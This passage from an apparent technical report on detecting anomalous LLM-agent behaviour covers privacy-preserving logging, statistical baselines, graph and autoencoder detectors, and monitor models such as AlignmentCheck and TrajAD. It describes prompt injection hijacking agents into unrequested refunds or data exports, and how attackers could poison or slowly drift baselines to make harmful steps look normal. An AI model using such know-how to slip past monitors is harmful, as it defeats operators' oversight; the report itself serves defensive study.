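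The gateway can also compute embeddings and delete the text. The tree model in Zavrak's study needs only 1,536 numbers per session. Because a program can update an average and a maximum after each call, the gateway never has to hold more than one call's text at a time. The embeddings can still reveal many anomalies that nobody anticipated. But if the detector raises an alert, an investigator has no text to read, and the shop can't recompute old sessions with a better embedding model.

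To keep evidence for investigations, the shop can hold the text in temporary memory until the detector has checked the session. If the detector raises an alert, the gateway saves the text to a restricted store. Otherwise, it deletes the text. If the detector flags 100 of the 10,000 sessions a day, the shop stores text from about 200 record uses a day instead of 20,000. This method suits detectors like Zavrak's, which check a session only after it ends.

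The main drawback is that the system keeps no text from sessions the detector misses, so an attacker who avoids the alert also avoids leaving that evidence. A random sample of unflagged sessions helps little. Even if the detector missed all ten bad sessions a day, a daily sample of 50 would include one of them only about every 20 days. It is better to save the text after other signs of trouble too, such as a customer complaint or a reversed payment, and to hold all text long enough for most of these to arrive. This means keeping everybody's text a little longer, and it doesn't help with complaints that come weeks later.

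### Whether embeddings are still personal data

An embedding may not be anonymous, even though people can't read it. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the shop stores an embedding next to a session number that leads to Ruth's order, 48213, the embedding is still data about her.

Removing the session number may not be enough. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University published a method that recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words) exactly from their embeddings. Many addresses and courier notes are shorter than that. Morris's team used different embedding models from Zavrak's, and an average over several calls is probably harder to reverse. But in a session with only one call, the average is that call's embedding.

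Someone with access to the same embedding model can also search the stored embeddings for texts about hospitals without reconstructing any of the texts. An operator should therefore treat embeddings as personal data, restrict access to them and set a deletion date. They are still safer than text, because an employee who browses the log cannot read them.

### What current specifications advise

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets common names for the fields of a trace so that different monitoring products can read it. The tool's name, the call's identifier and the type of error are ordinary fields, while the model's instructions, chat history, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in. The specification warns that these opt-in fields may contain sensitive information. Recording software should not capture the model's instructions, inputs and outputs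 by default.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle this content. The default is not to record it. The second is to record it in the trace itself, which the specification describes as suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules, for example in testing before launch. The third, which it recommends for live systems with sensitive data, is to store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace, so that the two can have separate access controls. Most engineers can then see that a refund call failed without being able to read Ruth's message.

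The specification also allows for a hook, which is code written by the operator that receives the content before the software records it. The hook can change the content or send it elsewhere, and the software should call it even for traces it does not sample. A shop could write a hook to compute typed fields or fill the temporary memory.

These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers of the old page to a new repository. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, capturing content is still opt-in there. This default is good for privacy, but it leaves a detector with little more than the metadata that did poorly in Zavrak's test. An operator who accepts this default without adding typed fields also limits which anomalies the detector can find.

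*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's applications, including the audit events it must record. The gateway records an event when it allows or denies a request and when an action fails. A denial is useful evidence that an agent is exceeding its task, and recording it requires no text. In one example, an agent asks to permanently delete a transaction but doesn't have the right to do so automatically. The event includes the type of action, its high risk level and the reason for the denial, but not the transaction.

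The minimum fields include the time, the outcome, a reason code, the application and key that made the request, the user for whom the agent acted and any person who approved the action. Zhu and colleagues also set rules for what to leave out:

- Passwords and access tokens must never appear in an audit event.
- An event about an export should give the number of rows, not the exported data.
- If the gateway hides a field from the agent, the event should name the field without giving its value.
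- A failure should appear as a general error class, because raw error messages can contain fragments of the data.

The rule about errors is easy to overlook, but a log without tool responses can still contain Martin's address if a failed call produces the message "cannot deliver to" followed by the address. Zhu and colleagues allow more detail in separate operational logs with their own access controls. Their gateway also stores the full content of proposed actions so that a person can review them before approval. A shop that adopts the protocol must still decide who can read those proposals and when to delete them.

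### A field list for the support agent

These choices could produce the log below for Ruth's session. "Transformed" means the log holds a code, a count, a yes or no, or an embedding instead of the original. "Dropped unless flagged" means the text stays in temporary memory and the gateway saves it only after an alert or a complaint.

| Field | In Ruth's session | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
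| Session number | Random number | Kept | Connects the three calls |
| Tool name, time and duration | Refund tool, 0.4 seconds | Kept | Reveals loops and unusual sequences |
| Outcome and reason code | Allowed, succeeded | Kept | Reveals denied and failed actions |
| Raw error message | None | Dropped | May contain personal data; the reason code is enough |
| Number of records returned | 1 | Kept | Reveals bulk access |
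| Staff account | Tom Birch | Transformed into a code | Connects actions under one account without showing his name |
| Order number | 48213 | Transformed into a code | Reveals repeated refunds on one order |
| Refund amount | €64 | Kept | Needed to find wrong payments |
| Refund compared with order price | Equal | Kept | Finds an excessive refund without the full order |
| Payment destination | Card ending in four digits | Transformed into "original card: yes" | The digits add nothing to the check |
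| E-mail recipient | Ruth's address | Transformed into "address on file: yes" | Finds messages to strangers |
| Source of each argument | Order number from the customer, amount from the lookup | Kept | Helps reveal planted instructions |
| Embeddings of arguments and responses | 1,536 numbers | Transformed from the text | Finds unusual content; needs a deletion date |
| Ruth's message and the agent's e-mail | Full text | Dropped unless flagged | Needed only to investigate |
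| Order data the agent needs | Price and payment method | Dropped unless flagged | Needed only to investigate |
| Delivery name, address and phone number | Martin's details | Dropped | The refund does not depend on them |
| Courier's note | Hospital stay | Dropped | The refund does not depend on it |
| Model's reasoning | Full text | Dropped unless flagged | Helps to explain the cause |

The shop should remove the delivery details and the courier's note from the lookup itself, because otherwise the text saved after an alert would still contain them. This also improves security, since an attacker can't hijack a refund session with a note the agent never receives. Sessions about a delivery need the address, so they should use a separate lookup with its own field list.

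Suppose the agent sends a refund to a bank account number it found in an old file. This log would record that the payment did not go to the original card and that an argument came from an unusual source, which should be enough for an alert. A false promise is harder to catch. If the agent tells Ruth by e-mail that she will also get a free lamp, the embeddings are the only recorded field that might reveal it. If they don't, the shop will probably find out when Ruth asks for the lamp. By then the gateway will have deleted its copy of the e-mail, but the shop may still find the message in its sent folder.

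## Learning normal behaviour from past sessions

The operator builds a baseline by summarising past sessions in a statistical model, then scores each new session by how badly it fits. The simplest models count tool calls and need only metadata. Richer models also use the order of the calls, their text or the links between them, so training them usually requires processing more personal data.

### Counting tool calls

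Suppose order lookups normally make up 50% of the agent's tool calls, e-mails 35%, refunds 14% and exports of the customer list 1%. These invented shares are the baseline. In the latest 200 calls, about ten minutes of traffic, the shares are 45%, 30%, 14% and 11%. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new mix is from the baseline:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i n_i\,\log_2\frac{n_i}{b_i}$$

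$b_i$ is the share of tool $i$ in the baseline and $n_i$ is its share in the latest calls. The divergence is zero if the two mixes are identical. Exports add 0.11 × log₂(0.11/0.01), or 0.38 bits. Lookups and e-mails each subtract about 0.07 bits and refunds add nothing, so the divergence is roughly a quarter of a bit.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much the mix varies when nothing is wrong. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose measuring this variation by drawing 5,000 random windows of 200 calls from the baseline and computing the divergence of each. They set the alert threshold at the value that only 0.5% of the windows exceed. For the shop this would be about 0.05 bits, so the extra exports would cause an alert. The paper contains no empirical test of the method. Its simulation treats every call as independent, whereas real calls come in sessions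 and customers ask for different things at different hours. A real shop should therefore expect false alarms in more than 0.5% of windows.

The KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent uses a tool that never appears in the baseline. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each mix with the average of the two. It never exceeds one bit, and *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends it when an operator wants to compare values across datasets. The same paper notes that the population stability index, another common measure, is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

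A change in the mix of tools an agent uses can matter even if every call is allowed. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) records an agent's first 50 steps and uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare later behaviour with them. It proves that the mix can drift without the agent ever taking a forbidden action, so a permission check would not detect the change. It demonstrates this in a 300-step simulation with six tools.

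Counting over a window works poorly for detecting a single bad session. One hijacked session that exports the customer list once raises the share of exports by only half a percentage point. With ten bad sessions a day, most ten-minute windows contain none. The method works better for changes that affect many sessions, such as a faulty model update. To find individual bad sessions, the shop can count events within each session, such as orders opened or calls repeated, and compare the counts with those from past sessions.

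Such counts can be very noisy, so an unusual count is more useful as one piece of evidence than as an alert by itself. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested these counts on a simulated company network rather than on AI agents. After 12 hours of learning, the baselines flagged unusual volumes and new pairings, such as a person using an unfamiliar device. They found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found only 7%. Combining signals from several detectors about the same person or device, and giving less weight to signals that occur often, found 62% of the attacks with 30 false alarms a day.

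### Scoring the order of calls

A Markov chain is a table of probabilities for what comes next, given the current state. For the shop, the state is the latest tool call. To build the table, the shop counts how often each tool followed each other tool in past sessions, then divides by the number of calls to the first tool. If the agent looked up orders 20,000 times and issued a refund directly afterward 6,000 times, the probability that a refund comes right after a lookup is 0.30.

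The shop can convert each probability into a surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability. A refund after a lookup has a surprise of 1.7 bits. If the agent exported the customer list after only 10 of the 20,000 lookups, that step has a probability of 0.0005 and a surprise of 11 bits. With some more invented probabilities, Ruth's session looks like this:

| Step | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
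| Session starts, look up order | 0.80 | 0.3 bits |
| Look up order, issue refund | 0.30 | 1.7 bits |
| Issue refund, send e-mail | 0.90 | 0.2 bits |
| Send e-mail, session ends | 0.85 | 0.2 bits |

The total of 2.4 bits is low, so Ruth's session is normal. Totals are misleading for longer sessions, though. A 20-step session with one export could total 30 bits (19 steps of 1 bit and one of 11), the same as 30 ordinary steps of 1 bit each. The export is hard to spot in the average too, because it only raises the average from 1 bit to 1.5. The shop should therefore also look at the most surprising single step.

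A step that never occurred in past sessions has a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, even if it is harmless. Smoothing solves this by adding a small number to every count. With ten tools and 0.5 added to each count, a step that never followed any of the 20,000 lookups gets a probability of 0.5/20,005, which is a surprise of about 15 bits. If the shop had seen only 200 lookups, the same step would get about 9 bits. The lower figure makes sense because a short history is more likely to lack steps that are normal.

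This method needs no attack examples and uses only the names and order of the tools. The drawback is that a refund of €640 instead of €64 gets the same score as a correct one. The chain also uses nothing before the latest call, so it can miss a harmful combination with a harmless step in between. The shop could use the two latest calls as the state, but ten tools would then produce 100 states, many of them rare. Canale tested a model of this kind on the simulated network. It found 58% of the attacks and raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

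### Predicting a violation from risk levels

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a Markov chain over risk levels instead of tool calls. After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It then applies twelve rules to these facts to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network is rated "violated".

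The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 traces. They used 285 of these to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another. A trace at the level "mild" moved straight to "violated" in 13% of steps. They raised the table of probabilities to the fifth power and calculated a 46% chance of a violation within five steps. The chance was 85% for research and communication tasks, but below 5% for system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a separate Markov chain for each type of task and raises an alert when the predicted probability passes a threshold.

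On the other 72 traces, Dhodapkar and Pishori compared the monitor with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku, a smaller language model, as a judge. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Violations detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Markov monitor | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |
| Keyword filter | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |
| Language-model judge, one step at a time | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
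| Language-model judge with the three latest actions | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |

The Markov monitor detected violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance and took less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the judges. It caught 36 of 38 violating traces and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe ones, but the sample is so small that one more false alarm would raise its false-positive rate by about three percentage points.

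The comparison also favours the monitor, because the rules that define its risk levels also produced most of the correct answers for the test. The judge had to decide what counts as a violation without those rules. The type of task also predicts most of the result. All 100 research and communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flags every research and communication trace and every data-handling trace, regardless of what the agent does, would catch 97% of all violations in the full collection, with 12% false positives, which is about as good as the monitor. The study therefore gives little reason to believe that the Markov chain itself beats a language model.

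The shop would also have to do a lot of work on the rules before using them, because they cover which tools the agent uses but not what an e-mail contains. If the shop classed customer records as sensitive, the rules would flag Ruth's session as a violation when the agent e-mailed her. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this kind of error may have inflated their violation rate for communication tasks. Their method needs no examples of attacks, but it needs labelled examples of violations, so it doesn't learn a baseline from good behaviour alone.

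### Rebuilding a session from a summary

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then rebuilds the input from that summary. If it has been trained only on good sessions, it should rebuild similar sessions well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error is the anomaly score.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applies this to agents. The system turns each step into an embedding, and a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order, compresses the sequence into 128 numbers. A second network rebuilds the steps from those numbers. Because a well-formed sequence can still be wrong for the task, the system also compares the 128 numbers with a summary of the user's task. During training, it moves each task's summary closer to the matching sequence and away from other tasks' sequences. For Ruth's session, it would check whether the three calls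 form a normal sequence and whether they suit a refund request.

Advani trained the system on 5,752 good sequences. Some were lists of commands in ordinary language and others were structured tool calls. GPT-5 created bad sequences by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good ones. In one example about a phone contract, the agent suddenly searches for new apps to download.

On this test, the system reached an F1 score of 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 0.63. Rebuilding the sequence helped less than one might expect from the autoencoder design. On the validation data, rebuilding scored 0.75 without the comparison with the task, the comparison scored 0.82 without rebuilding, and the two together scored 0.92. The inserted steps tended to make bad sequences longer than good ones, which may have made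 the bad ones easier to detect.

Advani also tested the system on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of the 3,802 attacked sessions in RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither test included good sessions, so the false alarm rate is unknown. F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, probably because 128 numbers cannot hold enough detail about a long sequence.

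Three simpler detectors used the average of each session's embeddings and did badly, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69. Averages and maximums of embeddings worked very well in Zavrak's results, probably because those detectors had labelled attacks to learn from. An average may contain evidence of an attack, but a detector trained only on good sessions hasn't learned which part of the average matters.

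Trajectory Guard can train its network without bad sessions but needs them to set its threshold, which Advani chose using validation data containing GPT-5's anomalies. The good sessions would pose a greater difficulty for the shop, because the system learns from the text of their requests and steps.

### Call hierarchies and workflow graphs

The same task can involve the same calls in a different order. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent can fetch the orthopaedic and psychiatric checklists in either order, but it should analyse the symptoms first.

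TraceAegis learns normal behaviour from good traces, using the tool arguments, responses and order of calls from gateway logs, without needing the agent's reasoning. It first arranges the tools in levels. Calls on the same level can happen in any order, but a call on a lower level must follow one on a higher level. It then splits each trace into short units, such as "analyse symptoms, recommend department, fetch orthopaedic checklist". A language model summarises similar units into rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks each new trace first for the order of its calls and then for whether the rule's conditions hold. In the shop, a rule could require a customer's complaint and a lookup of the same order before any refund.

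TraceAegis tests its method on a simulated clinic and a simulated purchasing department, with 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones created for each. Half of the abnormal traces used an unfamiliar sequence, and half used a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. The published figures imply that the versions with these scores wrongly flagged about 10 and 18 of 300 normal traces, respectively.

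TraceAegis's results depended heavily on the language model that summarised and checked the rules. In purchasing, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but it caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 with wrong content. In an exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order of steps. TraceAegis reports no false-positive rate for that exercise.

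Zavrak sees TraceAegis's need for labelled templates for each scenario as a drawback. The system requires no attack examples, but someone has to collect good traces for each kind of agent and check that they are good. A language model, possibly an outside company's, also has to read the arguments and responses in those traces.

Skynet represents a session as a graph. The nodes are steps, with details such as the agent's role, the tool and the status. The links connect steps that follow each other, pass on data or hand over work to another agent. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,494 good runs of household, science and web-shopping tasks. For each run, they produced altered copies that should still count as normal, for example with independent steps in a different order. They also produced copies with one deliberate fault:

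- an agent performs an action that belongs to another role
- a step takes its data from the wrong source
- a hand-over between steps is missing or added
- a loop of repeated attempts goes on too long

Two networks, one for what each step is and one for how the steps connect, learn to place the normal copies close to the original and the faulty ones further away. Zhang and colleagues then group the good runs into 150 clusters and score a new run by its squared distance to the centre of the nearest cluster.

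Skynet flagged 5 of 562 good test runs, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. It caught all 111 runs in one collection of attacks and all 200 in a collection of ordinary agent failures. On the more varied ATBench, it caught 83% of 497 bad runs. Recall there was lowest for planted instructions, at 74%, and for the agent's own failures, at 76%. In a separate run over all three collections, recall fell from 95% to 66% when the researchers replaced the 150 clusters with one. A single average describes normal behaviour poorly because normal tasks, such as a refund and a password reset, can differ from each other.

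Skynet's low false-positive rate may partly reflect how it was tested. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that the good and bad runs in its test come from different sources, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a run belongs to. Zavrak's results offer some indirect support for this. The best detector there learned from labelled attacks but still struggled to separate good from bad sessions within ATBench, and it would be surprising if one that had never seen an attack did so much better under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues argue that using independent datasets avoids bias, but avoiding it would also require good runs from the same datasets as the bad ones.

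Different data sources also make it hard to compare Skynet with competing detectors. In Zhang's tests, TraceAegis caught over 94% of bad runs in the two easier collections but only 35% in ATBench, where it received the same graphs as the other detectors instead of the gateway logs it was designed to use.

Skynet trains without real attacks, but its training still reflects some knowledge of what can go wrong, because its designers chose the four deliberate faults from those that known attacks and failures cause. This knowledge helps only moderately, since removing the faulty copies lowered recall from 95% to 91% and raised false positives from 0.7% to 1.1%.

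### One baseline for whom?

The shop also has to decide whose behaviour goes into each baseline. It can learn one baseline for the agent's role, one for each customer organisation, or one for each user.

A baseline for a role combines all sessions of the support agent, so it has plenty of data and describes a program rather than a person. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for detecting intruders on computers, applies this idea to ordinary software. It infers a program's type from its behaviour and compares that type with the program's declared identity. For example, it raises an alert if a web server starts searching through files like a search utility. The shop could use the same method to notice when its support agent behaves like its data-export agent.

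A shared baseline can miss an anomaly in one person's sessions because the same behaviour is normal for someone else. Suppose some clerks at the shop handle bulk returns, so 5% of all sessions open ten or more orders. Tom handles single orders, and only one in a thousand of his sessions opens that many. If somebody hijacks a session under Tom's account and opens ten orders, the surprise is 4 bits under the shared baseline, which is hardly remarkable, but 10 bits under Tom's own.

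A baseline this sensitive has to describe Tom. It would hold his usual working hours, how fast he works, what cases he takes and how often they end in a refund. If he slows down after an illness or starts working at night because of a new baby, the detector would flag that too. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers automated processing that evaluates a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, and such a baseline comes very close to it. Replacing Tom's name with a code changes little, because the baseline is useful only if the shop can link it to his next session.

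Individual baselines also take a lot of work to maintain. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, notes that each user's normal behaviour changes over time and that analysts who know the organisation have to adjust for it. Even then, such systems raise far more false alarms than analysts can review. Customers like Ruth, who may contact the shop twice a year, generate too little data to learn from.

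If the shop wants baselines for individuals, it can mix each one with the shared baseline. Marín and Chaudhary give the individual part a weight of $N/(N+300)$, where $N$ is the number of tool calls recorded for that person. With 600 calls, Tom's own history would have a weight of two thirds. A new clerk's history, with 30 calls, would have a weight of 9%, so the detector would rely almost entirely on the shared baseline for her. The 300 is a rule of thumb, which they advise operators to check on their own data.

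*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that trains one model for each role, compares users with colleagues in similar roles, and keeps a moving average of each user's activity, such as logins and downloads, that gives more weight to recent days. If each new day has a weight of 10%, a day's influence halves in about a week. The shop would need to store only one number per activity instead of a long history, but that number would still be personal data about Tom.

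The shop can often avoid baselines for individual staff by keeping a separate baseline for each kind of work. With one baseline for single refunds and another for bulk returns, the shop would detect the hijacked session under Tom's account, as long as it knew which kind of case the session involved. SafetyDrift's separate chains for types of task and Skynet's clusters use the same idea. Dividing baselines by task seems the best starting point. The shop should add baselines for individual staff only if tests on past faults show that the task baselines still miss something serious.

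A company that runs support agents for many shops has reason to build a separate baseline for each client. One client may allow refunds to bank accounts while another forbids them, and a shared baseline would treat such refunds as normal for both. Separate baselines also keep each client's data apart. Combining the data would usually require the clients' agreement, since the company processes it on their behalf. However, if a client has only one employee, its baseline is also a profile of that employee.

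### When the training sessions are not normal

All these methods depend on past sessions being mostly good. A month of the shop's traffic contains about 300 bad sessions. A Markov chain can tolerate this if the faults are varied. If they all involve the same step, such as an export after a lookup, the detector treats the step as rare but possible.

An attacker can also add such sessions deliberately, without access to the detector, because anybody can open the shop's chat window. In the earlier example, the agent exported the customer list after 10 of 20,000 lookups. If an attacker gets it to do so another 200 times during the training period, the surprise of that step falls from 11 bits to less than 7.

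TraceAegis is more vulnerable in that, by design, new traces can add permitted relations between tools but cannot remove old ones. A single bad trace can therefore make an unsafe order of calls look normal until somebody rebuilds the model without it. A table of counts is much easier to correct, since the shop can subtract the bad session if it still has the metadata.

An attacker could slowly manipulate a baseline that updates itself every day by increasing the number of exports a little each week, so that no week differs much from the one before. *From Admission to Invariants* avoids this by comparing behaviour with the original snapshot, although harmless changes also add up as differences from that snapshot. In Marín and Chaudhary's system, the automatic controller can tighten thresholds, but only a person can loosen them. This prevents an attacker from training the system to accept more,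 but the shop can end up with a detector that flags too much.

The training period may also be clean but too narrow. A baseline from July will not cover returns after Christmas. Canale's detectors learned for only 12 hours, which may explain some of their false alarms. Rare steps need especially long training periods. The shop needs about 20,000 lookups to see a step with a probability of 0.0005 ten times. The predictions of SafetyDrift's chain stopped improving much after only about 200 traces, but the chain has just five levels.

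Training on artificial sessions would avoid using customers' data. ProvAgent, for example, learns from good activity recorded in controlled environments. But real users may behave differently. Zavrak cites a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of the good data.

The shop could reasonably compromise by waiting a few weeks before learning from real metadata and typed fields. By then, most complaints and reversed payments will have arrived, and the shop can leave out the sessions they concern. It can also have someone check the rarest steps before accepting them as normal. Checking the ten exports in the example would take an hour, but if the text no longer exists, the reviewer may have to ask the staff involved.

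### Relearning after an update

A new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight. The agent might start looking up every order twice before a refund, which is harmless but unlike anything in the baseline. Adding a new tool changes behaviour similarly. If the shop introduces bank refunds, the step "look up order, refund to bank account" starts with a surprise of 15 bits, and the detector could flag every customer who chooses a bank refund.

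The shop can measure the change before release by running the old and new versions on the same set of tasks with invented customers. It should also run the old version twice, because agents' behaviour varies between runs even when nothing has changed. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' behaviour, measured this variation. Across repeated runs of the same tasks, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions over possible actions was 0.18 on one collection of tasks and 0.46 on another. It was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step and grew as the runs took different paths. A divergence of 0.2 between two versions could therefore reflect a significant change or just ordinary variation, depending on the tasks.

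Some patterns may persist when the model changes. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated part of their study with Claude Haiku as the agent and found that it moved from "mild" to "violated" in 11.6% of steps, compared with 11.9% for Claude Sonnet. They had only 19 traces from Haiku, too few for a firm conclusion, and both models come from the same company.

If the tests show a clear difference, the shop needs a new baseline. It should log the model and tool versions with every session, which involves no personal data, and check that different versions behave alike before combining their sessions. A shop with 10,000 sessions a day can collect 20,000 order lookups in about two days. A small business with 20 sessions a day would need almost three years, so it should use a simpler model of normal behaviour or keep part of the old baseline.

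Until the shop has enough data on a new tool, it can estimate normal behaviour from an existing category. For example, it might treat bank refunds as "payment". Neural networks need more care because they can produce an arbitrary score when a tool name was absent from training. Abbasi and colleagues largely corrected one such problem by hiding some tool names at random during training.

The detector is least reliable in the first days after an update, when new faults are also most likely. During that time, the shop can release the new version to a small share of sessions, lower the limit on refunds and rely more on signatures and typed fields. It shouldn't accept everything from those days as normal, because if the update made the agent send confirmations to the wrong address, the baseline would include that fault.

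## Using a language model to read the record

A monitor model is a language model that reads and evaluates an agent's trace. It needs no baseline, so it can work from the first day after an update. The operator describes the job in ordinary language, for example "decide whether the agent is doing what the customer asked". To decide this, the model has to read what the customer wrote.

### What the model reads and returns

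Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the trace it sees, when it gives a judgement, and how it arrives at a score. In Ruth's session, the shop could run the monitor before each of the three tool calls or once at the end. A check before the refund can stop the payment, while one at the end has more context, such as the e-mail to Ruth, but happens after the money has been sent.

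Pramod's monitors write a few sentences of reasoning and then give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A language model can score the same text differently each time, so Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores for each model they ran themselves. The monitor raises an alert when the average reaches a threshold. The operator has to find a suitable threshold by testing, because a score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of trouble.

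### Unusual actions and unrequested ones

A monitor model checks whether an action serves the user's request, which a statistical baseline can't do because it only measures how rare the action is. When the shop first introduces bank refunds, the baseline flags them because they are new. A monitor model should let such a refund pass if the customer's message says "my card has expired, please pay it into my account".

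The opposite happens if Ruth only asks when the lamp will arrive and the agent refunds it. The sequence of lookup, refund and e-mail is as ordinary as before, so the baseline gives it the same low surprise, even though nobody asked for a refund. Neither method catches a customer who lies about a broken lamp. A monitor model that reads one session at a time will also miss a change that only shows up across thousands of sessions.

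A language model's performance as a monitor depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. In the prompt-injection part, every transcript had a tool response containing a planted instruction, which the agent obeyed in 1,881 transcripts and ignored in 947. A monitor that read everything and judged the intent of the tasks had an AUROC of 0.521, which is close to guessing. When the same model judged the agent's current action instead, the AUROC was 0.985. Because the planted instruction appears in every transcript, a monitor that reacts to it also flags transcripts where the agent ignored it.

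In another kind of attack, a user divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless one by one. Asking about actions instead of intent lowered the AUROC only slightly for these attacks, from 0.960 to 0.952. When Pramod and colleagues counted only alerts that came between the first harmful step and the completion of the task, the best monitor succeeded in only half of these cases. Most of the other alerts came too early. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real traces may give different results.

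### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor in an open-source security toolkit from Meta. After each action, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action with the agent's reasoning. It returns an observation, an explanation and a verdict of true or false. There is no score to adjust, so the monitor's strictness depends on the model's instructions, which include assuming that the action is fine when in doubt.

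In one example, a user asks an agent to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. When the agent opens Dora's site, the verdict is "false", meaning no sign of an unintended goal. When the agent then opens a site the user never mentioned, the verdict is "true".

AlignmentCheck leaves out tool responses because an attacker could plant instructions in them for the monitor as well as the agent. This also helps privacy, because the note about Martin's hospital stay would reach the monitor only if the agent repeated it in its reasoning. But without tool responses, the monitor can't check facts. If the agent refunds €640 for order 48213, nothing in Ruth's request shows that the lamp cost €64. A shop that uses AlignmentCheck would still need the typed field that compares the refund with the order price.

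Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent receives even less information. According to Anthropic, it gets only the user's messages and the tool calls, so a plausible excuse in the agent's own messages can't affect its verdict. But Chennabasappa and colleagues consider the agent's reasoning valuable evidence, since a hijacked agent often states openly that it is sending money because of instructions on a website. Both positions are reasonable, and the better choice may depend on how honestly a given model describes its motives. Leaving out the reasoning is clearly better for privacy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that the company's system matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

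AlignmentCheck needs a large model. In Meta's own test, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 80% of hijacked actions, but the smallest models raised far more false alarms, which is a problem for an organization that wants to run the monitor on its own computers.

### TrajAD

A small model can do better with special training. *TrajAD* starts with 34,436 good traces of agents doing maths, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. The researchers damaged these traces at a known step, in one of three ways:

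- a reasoning error or a wrong tool call makes the task fail
- a loop or detour wastes steps without changing the result
- the task becomes impossible or is already complete, but the agent carries on

A language model then wrote the rest of each trace to fit the error. This produced 31,742 faulty traces, which the researchers paired with their originals for a total of 63,484. They knew the correct answers because they had chosen where to insert each error. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with the faulty step in 94.5%.

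The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and kept a tenth of the traces for testing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for good and faulty traces. To count as finding the faulty step, a model had to give the right step number and roughly the right content.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no special training | 64.2% | 9.1% |
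| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The gain in finding the faulty step is the more useful result, because an investigator who knows where a session went wrong can read one step instead of thirty. Still, TrajAD missed the step in almost half of the cases. The comparison covers only small models, so it provides little evidence about the large ones an operator could rent.

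The damaged traces may also be easier to recognise than real faults, because a language model wrote everything after the damage and the detector could have learned its style. The researchers trained another version without the simulated physical tasks, then tested it on them. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, nearly as high as with full training, although it found the faulty step in only 38% of cases. This suggests that TrajAD learned more than the topics of its training tasks, but it could still have relied on style, because the researchers had damaged the test traces in the same way.

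The shop could train a model for this method without any customer data. It could write sessions for invented customers and add errors, such as a doubled refund or a replacement sent after a cancellation. The trained model would still have to read real sessions in full, since TrajAD uses the reasoning and the tool responses, but it is small enough to run on the shop's own hardware.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

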